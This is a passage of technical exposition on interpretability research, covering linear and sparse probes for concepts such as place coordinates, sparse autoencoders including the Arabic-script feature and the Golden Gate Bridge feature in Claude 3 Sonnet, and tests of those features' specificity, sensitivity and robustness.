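The activations do contain some information about location beyond a place's country, though. Barenholtz removed everything that a place's country could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, its predictions still had a correlation of 0.55 with true latitude and 0.53 with true longitude. But when Barenholtz left whole continents out of the training data, the predictions for places on those continents were worse than always guessing the average.

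*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can get a rough map from word statistics. Nearby places appear together in text more often than distant ones. If how often two places appear together depends only on the distance between them, simple word vectors must contain wave-like patterns across the map, starting with very broad ones, and a linear probe can add these up to approximate a coordinate. The predicted patterns for US states also appeared in a large language model. Gurnee and Tegmark had presented their result as evidence that models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics", but since statistics can produce a rough map, it is more useful to ask how detailed a model's map is.

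### From the probe back to neurons

The residual stream's axes are arbitrary, so these probes don't show which neurons are involved. Gurnee and Tegmark searched the MLP blocks for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. They found several "space neurons". Readings taken along these neurons' input weights followed latitude or longitude for many types of place.

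Gurnee and Tegmark then set one neuron at a time to zero and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. For neuron 7,423 in layer 20 of the smallest model, most of these were about Europe, such as the last word of a sentence calling Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. For neuron 7,573 in the same layer, all ten were about climate, often the code for a type of tropical climate. They took the space neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features. But neuron 7,573 could just as well be a climate neuron, because climate varies with latitude and a neuron for either would line up with a latitude probe.

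### How many neurons a concept needs

A probe with thousands of weights doesn't show how many neurons are necessary. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) addressed this with sparse probing, which limits the probe to *k* neurons. In the three-neuron example, the best probe with *k* = 1 uses neuron 1. It identifies all three San Francisco texts but mislabels the one about Los Angeles as San Francisco. With *k* = 2, the best probe makes no mistakes, so this concept needs two neurons.

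Finding the best set is difficult in a real layer, since 8,192 neurons contain about 92 billion sets of three. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two groups. They trained a probe on these, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights, retrained it and repeated the process, going from 256 neurons down to one. For small *k* they also used a slower method that is guaranteed to find the best set among the neurons that pass the first filter. They did this for over 100 concepts in seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored each probe by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. (These are the two measures introduced earlier as specificity and sensitivity, not specificity in the medical sense.)

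Some concepts needed only one neuron. Most of these were properties of a whole passage, such as being in French, and the neurons were mainly in the middle layers. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the word "return" in Go code but not in code in other programming languages. Setting a French neuron to zero made the smallest model's predictions on French text 8 percent worse and barely affected its predictions on other text. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, removing a French neuron made predictions on French text only 0.2 percent worse.

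Gurnee and colleagues at first found many neurons that each seemed to pick out a single two-word expression, such as "social security", almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of three such neurons still separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked, because all three responded to "social security" but otherwise mostly responded to different things. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

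A concept can need several neurons without being in superposition. A model might represent "athlete" with separate neurons for football players, baseball players and so on, each of which makes sense by itself. We can recognise this case because only one of the neurons is active for each athlete. "Living female footballer" is harder to distinguish from superposition, because the model might combine neurons for living people, women and football, all active at once. A sparse probe would need three neurons for this concept, just as it does for "social security".

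The result also depends on the negative examples. If a researcher compares politicians' names with random words, the probe may find a neuron for people in general, and if the researcher compares them with other people's names, it may find one that responds to anything political. A high score can also be misleading when the negative examples include too few of the other things a neuron responds to. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest was on section headings, which were rare among the negative examples.

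### Whether the model uses the pattern

A probe can read information that no later layer uses. It can also learn things that aren't in the representation in any useful sense, by memorising the training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for memorisation in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). To check a probe that identifies parts of speech, researchers assign each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels, which it can learn only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. If it scores 95 percent on real labels and 90 percent on random ones, the 95 percent is little evidence that the representation encodes parts of speech.

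*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a forerunner of the location study, applied the same idea to cities by shuffling their coordinates. Shuffling doesn't help when location is correlated with something else, such as the spelling of a city's name. It breaks that correlation too, so a probe that relied entirely on spelling would pass the test easily.

To find out whether a direction affects a network's output, researchers have to check how the output changes when the activations move along it. Kim and colleagues developed an early form of this test for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They train a linear classifier to separate pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from other pictures, and call the resulting direction a concept activation vector. For each picture of a zebra, for example, they calculate how fast the network's "zebra"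 score would change if the activations moved slightly along that vector. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages this rate over all the pictures in a class and checks that the result differs from what random pictures give. Kim's method only estimates the effect of a very small change in the activations.

A stronger test removes the direction altogether. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) gives the formula

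*x*′ = *x* − ((*x* − μ) · *d*) *d*

where *d* is the direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average activation vector. In the three-neuron example, μ is (2, 1.5, 1.5), and the probe's direction is (0.71, 0.71, 0). Removing it turns the second San Francisco text, (4, 1, 1), into (3.25, 0.25, 1). The Los Angeles text, (3, 0, 1), turns into exactly the same vector, so no later layer could tell the two apart. If a real model's answers hardly changed after this, it probably wasn't relying on that direction. If they did change, researchers would still need to compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction, since any large disturbance can do damage.

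Recent tests of this kind have often found a gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down the direction of a probe for true and false statements into features from a sparse autoencoder. Switching off the features closest to the probe's direction seldom changed the model's behaviour. Choosing features by how active they were, as well as by their closeness to that direction, changed it nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6 percent of cases. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that in two small models, the features that drove a probe's score were largely different from those that drove the model's text.

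In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) gave the smallest Llama-2 model the title of a song, film or book and added a vector for a chosen year to the residual stream. This made the model more likely to give that year as the release date, so the model uses the pattern. But adding the vector worked only in roughly the first half of the model and had no effect from layer 20 of 32 onwards, even though a probe could still read the year there about as well as in earlier layers. This is probably because attention had already copied the date to where the model needed it.

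Modell didn't repeat the experiment with places. The best evidence that a model navigates by an internal map comes from a much smaller model trained only on taxi routes through Manhattan. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found a highly accurate street map in that model's activations and showed by intervention that the model uses the map to choose turns, but this doesn't show what a general language model does with San Francisco's coordinates.

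An intervention that works in one context may not work in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that normally pushed a model towards answering yes. When the model was asked questions about chakras, steering along this direction after a long conversation on the subject had the opposite effect to steering along it in an empty prompt.

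### The model's own coordinates

The researchers chose latitude and longitude as labels, but the model may organise places differently. Longitude is also an awkward label because 179 degrees east and 179 degrees west are close together but have very different numbers. Modell's method leaves the choice of labels partly open by searching for the functions of a place's location that are easiest to read from the activations. For places in the United States, it found one function that was easier to read than either latitude or longitude. Many of the other functions, after a rotation to simplify them, picked out individual states.

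This fits Gurnee and Tegmark's guess that the model locates each place relative to a mesh of reference points, some for large regions and some for small ones. They suggested looking for these points with sparse autoencoders, which don't need labels.

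## Splitting 512 neurons into thousands of features

A probe can only find a concept that someone has thought of and labelled, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns to rebuild each of a network's activation vectors from a few active features, and researchers then work out what each feature responds to.

Two teams published the method in roughly its present form in September and October 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it mainly to the residual streams of small Pythia models. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a layer of 512 neurons and examined the results in much more detail. ("Monosemantic" is the opposite of polysemantic.) A member of the first team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning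 to Ours* that both teams had followed an interim report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, though it was unclear how directly that report had influenced Anthropic.

Bricken and colleagues studied roughly the simplest language model that nobody could explain, a transformer with one attention block and one MLP block of ReLU neurons. They trained it on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. One of its neurons responded to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Because the model has only one layer, its neurons feed almost directly into the scores for the next token, which makes a feature's effect on the output easy to calculate.

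### From activations to features

The team ran the model on 40 million passages, recorded the 512 activations at 250 tokens in each, and shuffled the resulting 10 billion activation vectors. They trained the autoencoder on about 8 billion of these vectors, using each one only once.

Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector *x* into a list of feature activations *f*:

*f* = ReLU(*W*enc (*x* − *b*dec) + *b*enc)

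The encoder first subtracts *b*dec, a list of typical values for each neuron, from *x*. *W*enc has one row of 512 weights for each feature. To compute a feature's value, the encoder takes the dot product of that feature's row with *x* − *b*dec, adds the feature's constant from *b*enc and applies ReLU. A neuron does the same arithmetic, but there are many more features than neurons, and nearly all the features should be zero on any one token.

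The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation vector from the features:

*x̂* = *W*dec *f* + *b*dec = *b*dec + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *d*₁ is the first column of *W*dec, *d*₂ the second, and so on. Each column is one feature's direction, a list of 512 weights that gives the feature's effect on each neuron.

Training adjusts both sets of weights and both lists of constants to make this loss as small as possible, on average, over all the activation vectors:

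loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the real and the rebuilt activations. (Bricken and colleagues average it over the neurons instead of adding it up, which only changes the scale of λ.) The second is the sparsity penalty, called the L1 penalty, which increases with the total feature activation. The number λ sets its weight. The team also fixed the length of every decoder column at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving all its feature activations and doubling all its decoder columns.

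### A decomposition by hand

Many different combinations of the thousands of features can add up to the same vector of 512 neuron activations. The sparsity penalty determines which combination is used. We can see how in the earlier example of three concepts in two neurons, with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87).

Suppose both neurons have a typical value of 1, so *b*dec = (1, 1), and that training has already found the three directions. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same weights as the decoder. Let λ be 0.2 and each feature's constant in *b*enc be −0.1. A text that contains concept A at strength 2 has the activation vector (3, 1). Subtracting the typical values leaves (2, 0), and the encoder does the following:

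| Step | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product with (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Add −0.1 | 1.9 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Apply ReLU | 1.9 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder returns (1, 1) + 1.9 × (1, 0) = (2.9, 1). The first neuron is off by 0.1, so the reconstruction error is 0.01. The penalty is 0.2 × 1.9 = 0.38, and the loss is 0.39.

The vector also has other descriptions. A, B and C add up to zero, so activations of 3, 1 and 1 would rebuild (3, 1) exactly. But their penalty would be 0.2 × 5 = 1, more than twice as large.

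The penalty also helps determine which directions the autoencoder learns during training. If a dictionary (the set of features that an autoencoder has learned) had all three directions turned by 60 degrees, to (0.5, 0.87), (−1, 0) and (0.5, −0.87), it could still rebuild (3, 1) perfectly by using the first and third features at strength 2 each. But the penalty would be 0.8, compared with 0.4 for feature A alone at strength 2 with the original directions. The same is true of texts that contain only B or only C, so training on many texts would turn the directions back to reduce the penalty. This works only if the concepts often occur separately. If A and B always appeared together at equal strength, a single feature halfway between them would have a lower penalty than two separate features, and the autoencoder would learn that one instead.

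After training, the decoder can be read as a table:

| | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

Each column shows how much one feature raises or lowers each neuron. For example, each unit of feature B lowers neuron 1 by 0.5 and raises neuron 2 by 0.87. Each row shows which features a neuron is part of, and neuron 1 is part of all three. The table for the real model has 512 rows, and the version that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely has 4,096 columns.

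The encoder is less accurate when concepts occur together. With A and B both at strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 2.73), and the encoder gives 0.9, 0.9 and 0. It picks the right two features but at less than half their strength, and the loss is 1.57. Slower algorithms that search for the best combination can avoid this mistake. Bricken and colleagues tried several but decided against them, partly because they need more computation and partly because they might be too powerful. They could recover features that the language model itself cannot access, because it has only one pass through simple neurons.

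*Towards Monosemanticity* used separate weights for the encoder and decoder, whereas Cunningham and colleagues used the same weights for both. Separate weights help when several features have similar directions, because the encoder's weights for those features can point further apart than the decoder's, which makes the features easier to distinguish.

### What the researcher chooses

The figure of 4,096 features is a setting the Anthropic team chose, not a count of the concepts in the layer. The team trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features on the same kind of model, and the larger ones divided some features into narrower ones. Of the 4,096 features, 168 were never active in 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on less than one token in a million. The team left both groups out of its later analyses, which leaves 3,636.

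The team reduced the number of dead features by resetting them at four points during training. Each time, they looked for features that had stopped activating and reset their weights to match activation vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly.

The weight of the sparsity penalty, λ, is also a choice. A higher λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Cunningham and colleagues varied it, hoping to find a natural stopping point, but found a smooth trade-off. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break down the activations.

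### The Arabic-script feature

Bricken and colleagues tested four features in detail: those for Arabic script, Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits). They picked these because a program can reliably recognise such text, so these four aren't a fair sample of the dictionary. A feature for fantasy games, for example, would be much harder to check.

Arabic script has its own ranges of character codes, which the team used to score every token. Only 0.13 percent of the training tokens were in Arabic script, but they made up 81 percent of the tokens on which feature 3,450 was active. This share, the feature's specificity, rose from 25 percent at the lowest activations to 98 percent above an activation of 5. Most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text, so its weak activations on other text matter less than their number suggests.

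Its sensitivity was lower. In a random sample, the feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". The model's tokenizer often splits one Arabic character into two tokens, and the feature was usually active only on the second. Another feature was active on the missed prefixes, and a third on the first halves of split characters. To measure sensitivity and specificity together, the team calculated the correlation between the feature's activation and the score for Arabic script over 40 million tokens. The correlation was 0.74 for Arabic, compared with 0.8 for the DNA feature, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64. The team attributed the low base64 figure mostly to its own scoring program, which also counted other kinds of code, such as hexadecimal numbers.

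The tests of the feature's effect on the model's output are particularly useful because the autoencoder isn't trained on that output. To estimate how the feature changes the score of each possible next token, the team multiplied the feature's decoder column by the MLP block's output weights and then by the weights that turn the residual stream into token scores. The effect was close to zero for most tokens, but clearly positive for a separate group made up of Arabic characters and parts of them.

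They then removed the feature from real passages with

*x*′ = *x* − *f*ᵢ *d*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is the feature's activation and *d*ᵢ its decoder column. The model became worse at predicting Arabic characters and slightly better at predicting punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts. Finally, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at the highest activation they had seen. Instead of counting on, the model produced Arabic script.

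The Arabic feature doesn't seem to be just a copy of a single neuron. The team looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron, and Arabic script appeared only once in all of these lists. The feature's decoder column has weights with a magnitude of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest are negative. (A ReLU neuron can't go below zero, but a feature can still lower it from its typical value.) Because these weights could largely cancel out and leave the feature dependent mainly on one neuron, the team also searched for the neuron whose activation best matched the feature's over the same 40 million tokens. The best match, neuron 489, responds to many languages other than English, and Arabic accounts for only a very small part of its activity. It was also the best match for the Hebrew feature, with a correlation of just 0.1. Different languages rarely appear in the same place,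 so the toy models suggest that they would share neurons.

Most features seem to be spread out in this way. In a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reported training an autoencoder on a similar one-layer model. About 4 percent of the decoder columns were well explained by one neuron and another 4 percent by two to ten neurons. The other 92 percent were spread over many.

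A column spread across many neurons doesn't by itself prove superposition, but the Arabic feature is stronger evidence than most because its closest neuron is much less specific than the feature. An analyst who studied only single neurons would probably never have learned that the layer represents Arabic script.

### Rating features and neurons blind

To find out whether ordinary features were as clear as the four hand-picked ones, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, rated a random set of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team divided each one's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, so that the ratings wouldn't rest on the strongest examples alone. Jermyn formed an interpretation from all the examples and then scored the intervals separately:

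| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the interpretation? | 0–3 |
| How well do the strongly activating tokens fit it? | 0–5 |
| How well do the promoted next tokens fit it? | 0–3 |
| If some of those don't fit, do they have clearly different effect sizes from the ones that do? | 0–1 |
| How specific is the interpretation? | 0–3 |

The maximum score is 14, not 15, because the fourth question doesn't apply when the third gets full marks. By the team's rough standard, anything scoring above 8 was quite interpretable.

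Across 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, the median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about what the neuron represented. Intervals of high activation fitted the interpretations better than intervals of low activation, which could mean that the learned directions are slightly inaccurate.

The exact scores are uncertain because they come from one rater, who is also an author, but that doesn't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 0 and 12. The model's small size is a more serious limitation. Its layer of 512 neurons has extremely little room to represent everything from Tamil to software licences, so its neurons may be much harder to interpret than those of the larger models in the 2026 dispute.

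The team also had the language model Claude write an explanation of each feature and use it to predict the feature's activations on new text. Features again did better than neurons. But when the team randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model, the median score was even higher. Many of the shuffled model's features responded to a single token, which made them easy to describe and predict. So a feature can get a high automated score without reflecting anything the model has learned.

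A second automated test was more reliable. Claude read the explanation of a feature or neuron and judged whether it promotes a given token. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and Claude did no better than that for the shuffled model.

Cunningham and colleagues found similar results, with some exceptions. Their features scored clearly higher on automated tests of interpretability than single positions in the residual stream, which did no better than random directions. The features also scored higher than principal components in the early layers, but the gap shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. One feature was active only on apostrophes, though not all of them, and removing it mainly made a following "s" less likely. Other features responded to the apostrophes in words like "don't"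 and "I'll". The method worked less well on MLP neurons, where so many features died in some dictionaries that fewer remained than there were neurons.

### How much is left out

Even if every feature is clear, the dictionary might miss much of what the layer does. To measure this, Bricken and colleagues ran the model with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. This worsened the model's predictions 21 percent as much as setting all 512 activations to zero did, so they say the features recover 79 percent of the layer's contribution. A dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5 percent.

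These percentages make the autoencoders look better than they are, because setting a whole layer to zero does so much damage that almost any replacement scores well by comparison. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) report in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that their autoencoder for GPT-4, with 16 million features, scored 98.2 percent on this kind of measure. But GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations predicted text only as well as a model trained with about a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

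### TopK and JumpReLU

Combining ReLU with an L1 penalty, which Anthropic also did when it moved on to its production model Claude 3 Sonnet, causes a problem called shrinkage. The penalty is meant to limit how many features are active, but it also makes the active ones too weak. In the worked example, feature A came out at 1.9 although the concept's strength was 2, because exact reconstruction would have raised the loss from 0.39 to 0.40.

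TopK removes the penalty. The encoder calculates all the readings, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero:

*f* = TopK(*W*enc (*x* − *b*dec)), loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²

The idea comes from *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013), which used it to classify images. It lets researchers set the number of active features directly instead of trying out values of λ. To check for shrinkage, Gao and colleagues took trained autoencoders, fixed which features were active on each input, and searched for the activations that would give the best reconstruction. These were higher on average than the encoder's activations with ReLU, but not with TopK.

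TopK's drawback is that it gives every token exactly *k* features, whether the token is a comma or a word that depends on a whole paragraph of context. BatchTopK, a variant that *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses throughout, relaxes this requirement. For a batch of *B* activation vectors, it keeps the *k* × *B* largest readings across the batch, so one token can have more features than another. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold so that a token's features don't depend on which other tokens are in the batch.

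JumpReLU uses a threshold from the start, and a separate one for each feature. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, proposed it for sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind:

JumpReLU(*z*) = *z* if *z* > θ, and 0 otherwise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features)

Suppose a feature has a reading of 2 when its concept is present and 0.3 when something similar is present. ReLU leaves the 0.3 unchanged, which produces a false alarm. Subtracting 0.4 from both readings before applying ReLU removes the false alarm but lowers the correct reading to 1.6. JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 changes the 0.3 to 0 and keeps the 2. The penalty used in training counts active features and ignores their strength, so it doesn't shrink the readings.

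The threshold is hard to train because the standard method follows the slope of the loss. Moving the threshold slightly usually doesn't change the loss for a given input, so that slope is usually zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the average slope over many inputs, using the readings that fall very close to the threshold.

On Google's model Gemma 2 9B, they found that JumpReLU rebuilt activations at least as well as TopK when both had the same average number of active features, and five human raters found the two about equally interpretable. Both designs produced a few features that were active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these tended to be hard to interpret. Google kept JumpReLU for its later autoencoders, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2*. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, Google also added a penalty on features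 that are active too often.

Neither design is clearly better. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares them in transcoders, related networks that predict a block's output instead of rebuilding their input. JumpReLU left 41.2 percent of the features dead, compared with about 3 percent for the TopK versions. It was also sensitive to the penalty's weight, and many features died if the number of active ones fell too quickly during training. The choice between TopK and BatchTopK seems to matter much less for reconstruction. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), both explained 68 percent of the variation in a Llama model's activations with 32 active features per token.

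Better reconstruction with fewer active features doesn't necessarily mean better features. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active feature, but wouldn't explain how the network represents Arabic script or any other concept.

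## The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

The Arabic-script feature came from a model with one layer and 512 neurons. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) applied the same method, training sparse autoencoders, to Claude 3 Sonnet, the medium-sized commercial model that Anthropic had released that March. One of the resulting features represented the Golden Gate Bridge. It became famous because Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with this feature turned up.

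When Anthropic announced that version, it described the feature as "a specific combination of neurons" that activates when Claude encounters a mention or picture of the bridge. This description is slightly imprecise. The autoencoders take the residual stream as input, so the feature's direction doesn't show which neurons the feature depends on.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues looked for features in the residual stream halfway through the model. Its vectors are shorter than the lists of MLP activations, so training the sparse autoencoder takes less compute, and the team expected the middle of the model to contain abstract concepts. If several earlier layers each contribute part of a feature, those parts are also added together in the stream, but it doesn't yet include anything that later layers contribute.

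The autoencoders combined ReLU with an L1 penalty, as in the one-layer study. The team trained three, which differed mainly in size:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Living features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 12 million |

The team counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a few "dead" features may just be very rare. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt vectors explained at least 65 percent of the variation in the real ones. The team thought it quite likely that the full set of features was orders of magnitude larger than what they had found, and that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computing power than it took to train Claude.

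Whether a concept gets its own feature depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. The team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables). A concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of living features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion living features.

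A model can represent a concept even if the dictionary has no feature for it. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. The model might represent the others with combinations of features. The team notes that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

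### Grading a thousand activations

The bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary and is labeled 34M/31164353 in the paper. The team examined it alongside features for brain science, tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. They picked all four because their meanings seemed straightforward, so these features don't show how clear a typical feature's meaning is.

The first evidence was the text that activated the feature most. The paper's examples all name the bridge. One also mentions the park next to it, another the guards who protected it, and a third something people often compare to it.

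For Arabic script, a program could check the character codes. No such program exists for the bridge, because a passage can be about it without naming it. The team instead had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, grade how well the description "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted the text at each activation:

| Score | Relation between the description and the text |
|---|---|
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the text that activated the feature |
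| 2 | It is loosely related to that text, or related to something close by |
| 1 | It is related to the passage, but only vaguely or not near that text |
| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole passage |

Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 activations, and the team checked some of the grades by hand. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. The grades fell as the activations got weaker. Some of the weaker ones were on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

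Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations for this. The strength of the activation might represent the model's confidence that the text is about the bridge, or how central the bridge is to the text. The autoencoder might not have separated the bridge cleanly from related concepts. Overlapping directions could also interfere with each other, as in the example of three concepts in two neurons. Finally, "Golden Gate Bridge" might be a slightly wrong description of the feature, with the error showing up mostly at low activations.

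The team also checked whether features like this one were copies of single neurons. For each feature in a random subset from the smallest dictionary, they found the neuron in any earlier layer whose activation was most closely correlated with it. For 82 percent of the features, the best correlation was 0.3 or lower, which the team considered weak. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, by a researcher whose team had trained sparse autoencoders, calls 0.3 "insanely large". In a simulation with random activations, the best match among about 240,000 neurons was below 0.02. A correlation of 0.3 is much too high to be chance, but a neuron with that correlation accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in the feature's activation (0.3 squared), so it would be a poor substitute for the feature.

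### What most of the activations are about

The post's more serious objection is to the feature's name. Judging by eye from the paper's graph, the post estimates that strong activations, which are about the bridge, make up less than 10 percent of all activations, and perhaps only 1 percent. When the feature was active at a typical level, Claude 3 Opus had graded the bridge as irrelevant to the text. The post compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes what water does in extreme cases but not what it usually does.

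The way researchers choose examples can hide this. Templeton and colleagues divided the range between zero and the maximum activation into equal intervals and showed examples from each. Even if 90 percent of activations fall in the lowest interval, it gets no more examples than the others. The blind ratings in the one-layer study also used equal intervals, so its high scores don't measure how clear a feature is at a typical activation either.

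The team partly anticipated the objection. They don't expect very weak activations to mean much, and they found that rounding them down to zero could make features more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. They also argue that the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model does. Weak activations are often still loosely related to the concept. For example, the transport feature was weakly active on instructions about which parts go through which holes.

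The problem looks worse if one counts activations than if one adds up their strengths. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 10 on 100 tokens in text about the bridge and 0.5 on 900 tokens in text about other things. Then 10 percent of the activations occur in text about the bridge, but they make up 69 percent of the total activation (1,000 out of 1,450). If one counts only activations above 5, the feature's specificity is 100 percent.

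Naming the feature after the bridge is therefore reasonable as long as the definition includes the cut-off. Without one, the name can mislead anyone who reads the labels of all the features active on a token, since many of those hundreds of features may be only weakly active. The post gives the example of an alarm that shuts down an AI system whenever its "code error" feature is active. A low threshold would set off the alarm on many things that aren't code errors, and a high one would miss some real errors. The post also proposes measuring how often any feature on a token exceeds a given share of its maximum activation, which would show how much of the text the clear, strong activations cover.

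### Other languages and pictures

If the feature represents the bridge and not just the English words "Golden Gate Bridge", it should also be active on text about the bridge in other languages. The team took the first sentence of its Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in brackets. In every example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

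The feature was also active on photographs of the bridge. Claude 3 Sonnet can process images, but the team had trained the autoencoder only on text, so it could not have learned to link the words to the pictures. The model itself must represent both along a similar direction, much as CLIP does with its Spider-Man neuron.

These tests show that the feature detects more than a particular string of letters, but they are weaker evidence of how reliable it is. The team chose the pictures by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so we can't use them to estimate how often the feature would miss the bridge or mistake another bridge for it. The opening sentence of an encyclopedia article is also an easy test, because it refers to its subject about as clearly as any text could.

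### Passages the feature might miss

The roughly 1,000 graded activations all came from text on which the feature was active. This excluded any passage about the bridge that didn't activate the feature, so even perfect grades wouldn't measure sensitivity.

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had trouble measuring sensitivity. It is hard to collect a fair sample of text about a concept, and the feature may represent something narrower than its label. If the feature represented the bridge as a tourist sight, for example, it might be inactive in an engineering report on the bridge's cables. That would be a fault in the label and not necessarily in the feature. As a simple first check, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* suggests searching a large collection of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plotting the feature's activation at each occurrence.

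Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a test of sensitivity that doesn't need a label. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the feature and asked for ten new, similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. They applied this test to a dictionary of about a million features for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

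Such failures could mean the new texts were bad imitations. To check, human raters compared some of the texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that had activated it, without knowing which were which. They judged 79 percent of the failures to be indistinguishable from the feature's usual examples, compared with 83 percent of the real examples. So the features did fail to activate on text of the kind they seemed to represent.

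Most clear features did well on this test, which is some reason to expect that the bridge feature would too. But Tian and colleagues had to leave out nearly four fifths of the features they sampled, which were either too rare or not reliably active on shortened versions of their own examples, so the results apply mainly to common and fairly simple features. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The bridge feature comes from a dictionary more than 30 times as large as the million-feature ones, though for a different model.

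### Changing one word

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested whether features stay active when the text changes slightly in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They changed a single token in short texts and compared the most active features before and after, using two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B.

Replacing one word with a synonym left only 66 to 73 percent of the features in place, depending on the model and dictionary. When the researchers searched for the replacement that would change the features most, that share fell to roughly 20 to 30 percent. They could also switch off about 90 percent of the individual features they targeted. Some of the features they switched off had clear, consistent meanings.

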